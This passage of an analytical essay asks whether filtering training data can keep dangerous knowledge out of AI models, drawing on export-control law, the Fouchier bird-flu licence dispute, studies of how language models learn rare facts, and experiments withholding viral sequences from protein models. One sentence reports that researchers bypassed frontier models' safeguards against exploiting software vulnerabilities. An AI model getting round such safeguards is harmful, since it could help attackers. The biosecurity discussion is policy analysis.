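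None of these tests depends on whether a reader could derive the information. Suppose an engineer who wants to build a particular product works out the technology for it from a university textbook over a weekend. If that technology is unpublished and not commonly taught, e-mailing it abroad could still require a licence.

### Three documents

Suppose a government added bread that stays fresh for 30 days or more to its control list. The table shows how the tests would together apply to three documents. The tests come from different regulations, so no single country's law would work exactly like this.

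| | Textbook chapter on why bread goes stale | Published measurement of how fast one kind of loaf dries out | Bakery's unpublished 12-step process sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a commonly taught principle? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it come from research without a specific practical aim? | Mostly | Depends on why someone measured it | No |
| Is it public? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it peculiarly responsible for keeping bread fresh for 30 days? | No | Possibly | Three steps are |
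| Is it free to export? | Yes | Yes | Only without those three steps |
| Could a reader derive it? | Much of it | No, but anyone with a loaf and some scales could measure it | Perhaps a few steps |

In the last two rows, derivability and export controls give different results. The measurement can be exported without a licence although nobody could derive it, and the bakery would need a licence to export the three steps even if a good food chemist could work them out.

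The measurement is exempt from export controls only because it is public. Before publication, its status would depend on the country. Under the American rules, it would be exempt if the researchers intended to publish it and had accepted no restrictions. Under the EU rules, they would have to show that it was basic research, which would depend on whether drying bread in a laboratory has a specific practical aim.

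### The Dutch licence dispute

A Dutch court considered this question. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced results of a study of H5N1 bird flu and prepared to publish them in an American journal. Dutch officials had no general power to review a scientific paper for security risks. According to a presentation published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the government saw an export licence as the only tool it had. Fouchier applied for one under protest and received it in April 2012. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he might otherwise have faced up to six years in prison.

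His employer, a medical center, then asked the courts to rule that scientific publications don't need export licences. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court read exceptions to the rules narrowly and held that researchers can't decide for themselves whether their work is basic. In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds. The medical center had received the licence it asked for, so the lower court should not have heard the case.

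The appeal court therefore left open whether the study was basic research and whether the government had the right to require a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity policy researcher, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier called the work fundamental in the licence dispute but at other times described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Both descriptions could be sincere. Van der Bruggen wondered whether purely fundamental research still exists in the life sciences, since scientists now think about applications from the start.

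The dispute also shows that the public-domain test is awkward to apply to publication. A result is exempt once it is public, but an author may need a licence to send the manuscript that will make it public. Van der Bruggen thought publishing in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although the article might spread around the world within minutes.

### Controls on AI models

The US government applied these concepts to AI models in January 2025, when BIS issued a rule controlling the weights, or numerical parameters, of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computation than the most computation-intensive published model. So if one company had published a very large model, its competitors could have exported smaller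 closed ones freely.

The exemption for weaker models was broader than the usual public-domain test because it covered unpublished weights if a model at least as powerful was already public. In effect, it treated the published model as a substitute for the weaker closed ones. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that an interim rule released in November 2026 rescinds the earlier rule.

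The new rule mainly restricts access to computing power. It requires a licence to supply certain advanced chips to a data center that gives companies based in China and some other countries more than a set amount of remote computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that renting out a chip's computing power gives the customer no goods, software or technology. In the notation used earlier, the rule limits the budget t, whereas a training filter limits the starting knowledge y.

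The Commerce Department also tried to control particular models directly. On 12 June 2026 it sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this approach novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The statute defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item, and the regulations say "required" instead. The firm points out that the letter does not identify any item for which the models are necessary or required.

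This gap matters because the "peculiarly responsible" test can't be applied without an item and a level of performance. A general-purpose model might help with thousands of products without being peculiarly responsible for any of them. The government may have had good reasons for the restriction, since Mayer Brown cites reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards against finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. But those reasons concern what the models can do, while the definitions of technology were written for information about making goods. The dispute may never produce a clear ruling. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

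### What a filter could borrow

Like the secrecy rules on published facts, the public-domain test would exempt nearly everything in a training set. The purpose test isn't much better, because a classifier can't determine why someone did the research, researchers describe their aims differently to different audiences, and a result found out of curiosity can be just as dangerous as one from an applied project.

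A filter could use "commonly taught" as a reason to keep a fact, and a developer could measure this roughly by counting the textbooks and course notes that contain it. This would protect widely used facts that can't be derived, such as the genetic code, but it wouldn't show which of the remaining facts to remove.

The "peculiarly responsible" test is the most useful of the four, because it directs attention to what makes the difference between an acceptable level of performance and a dangerous one. Let P(S) be the best performance that someone can achieve with a body of knowledge S. In the BIS example,

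P(A, B, C) = 399 MHz and P(A, B, C, D, E) ≥ 400 MHz.

A filter that used the test would keep A, B and C and flag D and E for possible deletion. It would not generally favor principles over particulars, or the reverse. D could be a temperature, a sequence or a method that applies to many products.

A developer would have to adapt the test in two ways. First, if D and E work only together, deleting either of them is enough. Second, there may be more than one route to the same performance. Suppose a manufacturer could also reach 400 MHz with A, B, C and a different technology, F. The choices are then:

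| What the filter deletes | Can someone still reach 400 MHz? | What else is lost |
|---|---|---|
| D | Yes, with F | Other uses of D |
| D and F | No | Other uses of D and F |
| C | No | The ordinary 399 MHz product, and other uses of C |

Deleting C blocks both routes but removes something every ordinary manufacturer needs. The "peculiarly responsible" test favors deleting D and F, but the test works only if the developer knows about F. Export officials have the same difficulty, but they can add F to a control list when they learn of it. A developer who learns of F after training has to retrain the model or rely on unlearning, which has worked badly.

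D can meet the "peculiarly" test and still have harmless uses. Under the General Technology Note, required technology remains controlled even when someone wants it for an uncontrolled product. This is tolerable in export law because a manufacturer with a harmless use can apply for a licence. Deleting D from the training data affects everyone who uses the model, so a developer would have to give much more weight to its harmless uses than an export official does.

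The hardest part is setting the threshold. Export lists contain many numerical limits, and the EU's 2025 regulation is 251 pages long. Even these limits don't settle every case, because a product at 399 MHz may be nearly as useful as one at 400. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's guidance for researchers, explains that governments can also control unlisted items, including some just below the limits.

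The test can become very broad when a control list sets no numerical threshold. For example, BIS controls certain aircraft for being specially designed "for military use", without specifying a performance level. Its definition of "required" then covers any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use, "regardless of significance". A filter that similarly defined the hazard as anything peculiar to a certain weapon would delete trivial details along with important ones.

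If a developer can set a reasonable threshold, the test provides part of the connection to the hazard that derivability lacks. But it doesn't show whether a model could work out deleted information again, because D might follow from A, B and C in a few lines of algebra.

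## Why language models learn regularities quickly and rare facts slowly

P3, the premise that removing principles from training data achieves little while removing particulars has a lasting effect, is partly a claim about how language models learn. A model can learn a regularity from every text that follows it, but it can learn an arbitrary fact only from texts that state it. A developer could therefore remove a rare fact by deleting five documents, but could delete thousands without removing a common regularity.

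### How shared patterns add up

During training, a program measures the model's error on some examples and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. If many examples share a pattern, their changes point partly in the same direction and add up. Only the examples that contain an arbitrary fact reinforce it in this way.

A toy model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model has to learn the baking temperatures in 99 bread recipes, which average 220 °C. Its prediction for recipe i is

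w + uᵢ,

where all the recipes share w, and only recipe i uses uᵢ. Both start at zero. Let rᵢ be the current error on recipe i and r̄ the average error. Each training step changes uᵢ in proportion to rᵢ, and w in proportion to the sum of all the errors, 99r̄. Then

- the average error shrinks in proportion to 99r̄ + r̄ = 100r̄, and
- the gap between one recipe's error and the average shrinks only in proportion to rᵢ − r̄, because changing w moves every prediction equally.

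The model therefore learns the average 100 times as fast as it learns what is peculiar to each recipe. With small steps, the average error falls by 99% before the gaps fall by 5%. At that point the model gives almost the same temperature for every recipe. If one recipe appeared ten times in the data, the model would learn its peculiarity about ten times as fast.

Suppose the developer deletes one recipe before training. The model can't learn how that recipe differs from the rest, but it will still guess something close to 220 °C. To remove the regularity, the developer would have to delete nearly all the recipes. P3 describes this pattern, although for bread the guess would probably be good enough.

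### Repetition and forgetting

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) measured the effect of repetition in real models. For each quiz question, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mentioned the same entities as the question and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more such documents, across several question sets and training corpora. The researchers also found causal evidence for this effect, so the correlation isn't just due to questions about famous subjects being easier. They estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data.

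Repetition matters partly because models forget. Chang and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), tracked newly learned facts as training continued and found that forgetting followed a power law, fast at first and then slower. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model in smaller batches, with fewer examples per update, it forgot faster and could learn fewer facts. Presumably a fact has to come up again before the model has lost most of what it gained from the previous mention. This is unlikely for a fact that appears in only a few documents in a very large corpus.

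More recent work combines repetition and model size in one formula. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 16 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from fields with millions of publications to specialties with fewer than 50. An automated system then checked whether the references were real and accurate. The results roughly fit

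quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the results. Model size and topic size together explain 60% of the variation.

In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 0.22 among the Llama models, and a tenfold increase in publications raised it by about 0.08 across all the models. If the two figures can be combined, a model ten times as large would do equally well on a topic with about 600 times fewer publications (10^(0.224/0.080)). This probably overstates the advantage for any single fact. A larger field contains more facts as well as more mentions of each, so 600 times as many publications doesn't mean 600 times as many repetitions of each fact.

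Smith, Shock and colleagues suggest that models represent more facts than they have dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere with one another. They propose that repetition strengthens the signal for a fact, and that extra parameters reduce the interference. They acknowledge that their results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

### How much a model can store

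Models rarely fail to learn a particular fact because they lack capacity. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of up to half a billion parameters on artificial biographies, showing them each fact 1,000 times. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. As a working rule, storing B bits of knowledge required about B/1.8 parameters.

By that rule, the amino acid sequence of green fluorescent protein, which takes about 1,029 bits to specify, would need fewer than 600 parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 12 million unrelated sequences of that length if it stored nothing else. But a sequence that appears in only three papers falls far short of 1,000 exposures. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a common fact, such as the capital of the United States, might appear 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia-style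 data and a million times in one pass through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

Capacity does affect how many facts a model can store. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Li also reports a higher estimate of capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from Morris and colleagues (2025), who separated what a model had memorized from what it had generalized. They found that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize.

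Li compared reasoning skill with the recall of rare facts. Other researchers had found that models' capability relative to their size, as measured by standard tests, doubles about every three and a half months. Li thinks this holds for skills, which better training can compress into fewer parameters, but not for facts that a model can't infer from anything else. To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and excluded any that a model could answer by applying a rule. Among 93 models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count.

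Newer models were hardly better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, accuracy changed by a statistically insignificant 0.13 percentage points a month after accounting for size. Li calculates that the change would have been about 1.3 points a month if facts compressed as skills do. This fits the earlier definition of derivability. Better training improves the reasoner R, as the FrontierMath scores suggest, but it doesn't let a model of fixed size store many more arbitrary facts.

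The experiment may exaggerate the relationship with size, because Li dropped any question as ambiguous if a stronger reference model got it wrong and a weaker one got it right. Some of those questions probably were ambiguous, but dropping them all would make larger models look more consistently better than they are.

### The singleton argument

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model must make false statements about arbitrary facts at a minimum rate. The paper defines arbitrary facts as ones whose truth can't be determined from the training data. It finds no comparable statistical reason for errors about systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic.

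Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model (one with no training after pretraining) to be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Eighty famous people have ten statements each, and another 200 people have one each. The theorem uses the proportion of statements that are single mentions, or singletons, which is 20%, rather than the proportion of people mentioned only once, which is 71%.

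If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it is a singleton, in which case the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. The next statement from the same source should therefore have about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed. The data contain nothing about a new person's birthday, so a model that gives a date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

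The predicted errors therefore concern people missing from the data, not the 200 who appear once. A model could memorize all 280 birthdays and still get roughly 20% of new birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some learning procedure can achieve about this error rate. So the theorem supports deleting every copy of a fact, but gives no reason to think one surviving copy would be harmless.

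The full bound for birthdays is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of singletons, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things are true. With s = 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is:

| Birthday statements in the data | Minimum error rate |
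|---|---|
| 1,000 | None, because the bound is negative |
| 1 million | About 8% |
| 100 million | About 18% |

So "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large datasets. The original version of the theorem has a different limitation. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without another assumption, the theorem's main bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

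The errors aren't inevitable after further training. Developers can teach a model to say that it doesn't know. It would then be wrong less often, though poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense, and it still wouldn't know the birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that most popular tests discourage such answers because a model can earn points by guessing but not by admitting ignorance.

This strongly supports the half of P2 that says particulars can't be rederived, as long as they are arbitrary. The theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays nearly satisfy this, but many technical particulars don't. For example, someone who has read 98 bread recipes can make a good guess about the 99th.

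### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, the researchers gave a model an article's text up to the point where the fact appeared and asked it to continue, or asked a question with the same text as context. To test recall, they asked for the fact without the article, in different wordings and in both directions. For instance, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club.

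The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without step-by-step reasoning, failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. The results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro show that rarity mainly affected recall:

| | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |

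This complicates the older explanation that large models do badly on rare facts because they never learned them. But even an obscure Wikipedia article probably appears in training data more often than a detail from two specialist papers, since other websites copy Wikipedia and developers value it as training data. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name both the field and one genuine work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. So a fact repeated too few times in the training data probably is missing from the model.

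This distinction matters when testing a filter, because a filtered model that fails a direct question may still have learned the answer from a document the filter missed, and might produce it when a user supplies the surrounding text. A storage test like the one Calderon and colleagues used would be more informative than direct questions.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning before answering helps models recall facts, even when there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The models may have inferred or guessed some of these unstored facts, and the storage test may have wrongly classed others as unstored.

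To investigate why reasoning helps, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra computation therefore helps by itself, although on the first set performance improved only until the filler was about 2,000 tokens long and then got worse.

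Reasoning worked better than filler because the model wrote down related facts that helped it reach the right one. With reasoning switched off, the model still got most of the benefit from being given a short list of those facts. But false facts in the reasoning made a false final answer more likely.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without access to sources and found that more reasoning didn't consistently make them more accurate. One model, GPT-5 mini, made more false claims when it reasoned for longer. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the paper mainly compared different amounts of reasoning, while the other two experiments compared some reasoning with none. The results are compatible if the first stretch of reasoning provides most of the benefit, as the filler experiment suggests.

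Reasoning helped little with facts that the models hadn't stored, which is the important result for filtering. If a filter really has removed an arbitrary fact, a larger reasoning budget t won't let the model recover it.

### Closed-book scores in 2026

Closed-book tests measure how many facts a model can produce without searching. One, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), has 1,000 short questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, about three-fifths of the answers are dates, people or numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported scores on this test of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

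*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of 6,000 questions for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test's main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it, and refusals have no effect. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8.

Models improved considerably during 2026. On the original questions, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis listed early in the year was 56%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It later listed 67% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version aren't comparable with the old ones. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score, 54.

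Even the most accurate model on that list failed about a third of the questions. Developers don't publish the sizes of these models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from storing more facts and how much from recalling them better.

Models also differ in how they respond when they lack the right answer. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the original questions correctly. In the remaining cases, it gave a wrong answer 86% of the time instead of abstaining or answering partly. A user who asks such a model about a deleted fact may therefore get a false answer stated confidently. This could waste a malicious user's time, but it could equally mislead a legitimate researcher.

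### Rare documents, larger models and search

Rare facts are easier to remove from training data. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the documents that state a fact. If there are 5,000 such documents, about 250 will remain, which may be enough for a large model to learn the fact. If there are only five, there is a 77% chance that none will remain, assuming the filter's misses are independent. The misses may be correlated, since five papers from the same laboratory might all use a term that the filter doesn't recognize.

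Some facts that can't be derived are still common. The genetic code is one example, and it is far too common in training data to remove, so removal works best for facts that are both rare and underivable.

The number of documents needed to learn a fact depends on the size of the model. Calderon and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the facts they tested, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion. Li describes a similar change over time, using the titles of challenges in a Chinese university's annual hacking contest. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the titles. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 from one year's contest. So a few documents missed by a filter could matter in much larger models, even if they do no harm in small test models such as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

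Further training can also restore a deleted fact, as it did for the filtered protein models. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn new facts in fine-tuning more slowly than facts that fit what they already know. Learning the new facts also makes them more likely to make things up. This makes it harder to restore a large body of deleted knowledge, but probably not much harder to restore a few facts.

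Search is a simpler way to handle rare facts, because a model that can look up a fact doesn't have to memorize it. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models relevant documents made their accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in training. But models with search still make errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test on difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 gave false information in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search reduced citations of nonexistent or wrong sources from 38.6% to 7%, but the model still misreported what its sources contained 29.5% of the time.

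Filtering a published fact out of the training data is only as effective as the developer's control over what the model can read after training. A company that runs its own model can block certain searches, but anyone who downloads an open model can connect it to whatever sources they like.

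## What protein models lose when viral sequences are withheld

Most of the evidence so far for P2, the premise that a capable reasoner can rederive principles but not particulars, comes from facts such as coin tosses and birthdays, where knowing one doesn't help predict another. Biological sequences are different because related organisms have similar sequences. If a developer withholds the sequences of some viruses, a model might still infer part of what is missing from the rest of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues, whose filtered protein models were mentioned earlier, ran the closest direct test of this.

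Developers of biological models have a practical reason to filter training data. A chatbot can decline a dangerous request, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a biological model can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request.

### What a protein model predicts

Protein models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in protein chains. For each one, the model gives a probability for each of the twenty standard amino acids. The training uses no labels for what the protein does. The model improves because evolution has left patterns in the sequences, such as positions that hardly ever change.

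Maiwald and colleagues tested their models on three tasks. The simplest repeats the training exercise on proteins the model hasn't seen. As with usable information, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, but it is measured in nats instead of bits because the logarithm is natural. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all twenty amino acids gets a penalty of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, and one that gives the right answer a probability of one half gets a penalty of 0.69 nats.

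Another task is to predict the effects of mutations. The score for replacing one amino acid with another is

ln p(new) − ln p(original),

with that position hidden. For example, if the model gives the original a probability of 0.40 and the replacement 0.04, the score is ln 0.1, or about −2.3, which suggests that the mutation is harmful. The researchers compared the order of these scores with laboratory measurements of the same mutations. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The models had never been trained on the measurements, so any success had to come from patterns in the sequences.

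When a protein chain folds into its shape, distant parts of it come together. The remaining task was to predict which pairs of positions touch, counting only pairs at least 24 places apart along the chain. A simple classifier, fitted to only 20 non-viral proteins, made these predictions from the model's internal signals.

### Four filters and five sizes of model

The models follow the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, and range from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full training set had about 49.5 million sequences. The researchers also made four filtered versions, each of which removes everything that the narrower ones do:

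| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viral proteins, and other proteins with similar sequences | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

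Every model was trained for the same number of steps, so a filtered model differs from an unfiltered one of the same size only in its training data. No model of the largest size was trained with either of the two narrowest filters.

### A gap that grows with size

The table shows how removing all viral proteins affected performance on viral proteins. The last column shows how much more the error rose when the filter also removed similar non-viral proteins.

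| Parameters | Increase in prediction error (nats) | Change in correlation with measured mutation effects | Further increase in error without similar proteins (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

An increase of 0.173 nats is equivalent to going from choosing among five equally likely amino acids to choosing among about six. The changes in mutation prediction are statistically significant only for the two largest models. Predictions of which positions touch in the folded protein also got worse, by 2.8 percentage points at the largest model size.

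Performance on non-viral proteins barely changed. Prediction error changed by at most 0.008 nats at any model size, and contact prediction improved slightly in the two largest models.

The filtered models improved at viral proteins as they grew, but less than the unfiltered models did. Between the smallest size and the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation with measured mutation effects on viral proteins rose by 0.196, and the filtered model's rose by 0.071. The filtered model's gain was thus 36% of the unfiltered model's (95% interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins it was 99% (96% to 103%).

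In the notation used earlier, a larger model is a better reasoner R with the same starting knowledge y. On FrontierMath, better models solved nearly all the problems that earlier ones could not, because the answers followed from what was already known. Here, a model with 375 times as many parameters made up only part of the difference. Longer training widened the gap in viral prediction error, which nearly tripled between 25,000 and 150,000 training steps at 650 million parameters.

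But both 36% and the bottom of the interval are above zero, so some of what a model needs to judge a viral mutation is evidently true of proteins in general.

### Which related data help

Similar non-viral proteins provide some of the missing information. Removing them along with the viral sequences raised the largest model's error on viral proteins by about 0.26 nats, and keeping them prevented about a third of that increase. In the 150-million-parameter model, keeping them prevented only about a seventh of the increase. Larger models seem to make better use of related sequences, so a filter that removes only proteins labeled "virus" may leave more usable information about viral proteins as models grow. Similarly, a filter that deletes the gravitational constant but leaves in the Earth's mass may leave enough information to derive the constant.

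Other viruses helped much less. When a 650-million-parameter model was trained without only some virus families, its predictions got worse mainly for those families and stayed about the same for the rest. Predictions for a few of the remaining families also seemed to get worse, but most of these families had so few test sequences that the estimates are unreliable. This pattern is what one would expect if much of a family's sequence records its own evolutionary history, as Beatty's contingency thesis suggests.

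Narrow filters look efficient. At the same size, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but increased the error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

Maiwald and colleagues also separated the mutation measurements into those of stability (whether a protein stays folded) and those of fitness (how well the protein, or the virus carrying it, does its biological job). At the two largest model sizes, filtering hurt predictions of viral fitness more than those of viral stability. One explanation is that folding depends on physical regularities that all proteins share, whereas doing a job well depends on whatever the protein has evolved to work with. If so, physical regularities transfer to unseen families better than historical ones, much as P2 would predict.

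This reading goes further than the paper's claim that transfer seems to depend on the type of prediction. The evidence for this reading is also thin. One collection of tests had only six measurements of viral stability and the other had five. The stability tests may also simply have been easier.

Some evidence suggests that training on other organisms can improve predictions about viruses. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* reports surprisingly large gains on viral proteins after training on human proteins alone. However, the older models that guided this training had been trained on viral proteins, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the human proteins.

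### One family of viruses

The losses were very uneven across viral families, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in prediction error among families with at least 20 test sequences. They were also the only family in which mutation prediction clearly got worse.

The likely reason is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. Their average error on that family was 1.05 nats at the largest size, compared with 1.64 on the next-best family. Filtering had little effect on families that the unfiltered models predicted badly, because there was little ability to lose.

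At 650 million parameters, the filter raised the error by 0.361 nats on human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens, by 0.070 on those that are, and by 0.008 on influenza A, which the researchers counted separately. The filter therefore had much less effect on the listed pathogens, where a biosecurity official would most want it to work, than on the unlisted viruses. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viral proteins, so the filter might have a larger effect on a better design.

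The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so they can't say how much results would vary between runs. They used a single architecture and stopped after less than a third of the original ESM-2's training steps. None of the three tasks measures the ability to cause harm, and nobody has yet worked out how to convert a change in prediction error into a change in risk.

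### What developers have withheld

The developers of two well-known biological models removed viral data before release. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes the open version of ESM3, a model that can design proteins from partial descriptions. The company excluded virus-related data from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also removed potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do.

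Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA instead of hidden amino acids. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained it on genomes from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes and viruses that infect bacteria, but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. They wanted to share the model openly without spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease.

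The exclusion seems to have worked as intended. Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses. When testers tried to generate such proteins with it, the results were effectively random. This failure is striking because human viruses depend on human cells, and the model had 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of training data that included human DNA. But there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much of the weakness came from the exclusion.

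Evo 2 also learned the genetic code, including the variants that some microbes use, although no one had labelled the genes. The code is as contingent as any viral protein, but nearly every genome in the training data uses the standard version, so removing one group of organisms can't prevent a model from learning it.

### Controlling data before publication

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose acting earlier, by controlling who can obtain certain new data. Two members of the team, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also worked on the protein experiment. The proposal sorts data into five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers sequences and structures from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The higher levels mostly cover data that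 connect a virus's sequence with how it behaves, and the controls get stricter as pandemic potential increases. At the top levels, approved researchers would run their programs on a secure computer instead of taking the data away.

The three approaches draw the line in different places:

| | What counts as sensitive | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open | Viral data, some proteins from listed organisms, and some descriptions of function | The organism, a government list and keywords |
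| Evo 2 | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | What the virus infects |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | New viral data, especially measurements of what sequences do | What a model could learn from the data |

Neither developer chose what to remove based on whether a model could derive it, although the Evo 2 team tested afterwards how the model performed without the excluded genomes. Public databases already label sequences by organism, so sorting them that way is easy to automate, and P5 is much less of a problem here than it is for text.

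Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a virus's behavior can't be derived from its genes alone, because they think cells and organisms are too complex and noisy. They therefore treat measurements of function as especially sensitive. If they're right, someone with the sequence still lacks important facts that only experiments can provide. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and say the levels would need revising if models can generalize well enough from such limited data.

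The protein experiment offers some evidence against the assumption. The largest unfiltered model was trained only on sequences, yet its rankings had an average correlation of about 0.26 with the results across 18 sets of viral measurements. That is better than chance but far too weak for the rankings to replace the measurements. The assumption looks roughly right for now, though that may change.

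Bloomfield and colleagues also define their data levels with a phrase they criticize as vague in existing US policy. That policy asks scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to have a dangerous result, and the proposed levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn certain things. They want an expert board to turn these descriptions into objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Until that happens, their scheme is harder to apply than a filter that just checks which organism a sequence came from.

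### Prediction without reasoning

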